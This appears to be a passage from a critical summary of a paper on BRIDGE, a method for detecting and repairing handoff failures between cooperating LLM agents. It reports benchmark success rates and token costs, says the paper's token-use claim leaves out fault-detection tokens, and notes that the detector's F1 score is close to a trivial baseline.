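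Su and colleagues tested BRIDGE on TeamBench and on SILO-BENCH, where agents must combine information that each holds separately. The figures are the shares of tasks the agents fully completed.

| Model | TeamBench, without / with BRIDGE | SILO-BENCH, without / with BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48.9% / 60.0% | 63.3% / 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 46.7% / 52.2% | 68.9% / 77.8% |

Repairs can also do harm. BRIDGE therefore makes only the kinds of repair that helped often enough in earlier trials, where the researchers damaged a handoff and ran the task with and without the repair. When DeepSeek's agents made every possible repair on SILO-BENCH, success fell from 63.3% without repairs to 56.7%, though with 90 tasks this drop could be due to chance. With a plain checklist instead of the record of who needs what, the system reached 68.9% and kept about half of its full gain.

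The paper's claim that BRIDGE increases token use by as little as 2.0% leaves out the tokens used to look for faults. With those included, the increase is about 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 50% for DeepSeek. With Terra, BRIDGE also skipped all the repairs that use many tokens, so it is unclear what produced the gain of 8.9 points on SILO-BENCH.

Faults are still hard to find. On 562 records from MAST, half of them with a confirmed handoff failure, BRIDGE reached an F1 score of 69.8% with Terra. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures found, and a program that raised an alarm for every record would score 66.7%. If BRIDGE's detection is this weak during a task, many of its alarms will be false, and holding back most repairs is sensible.
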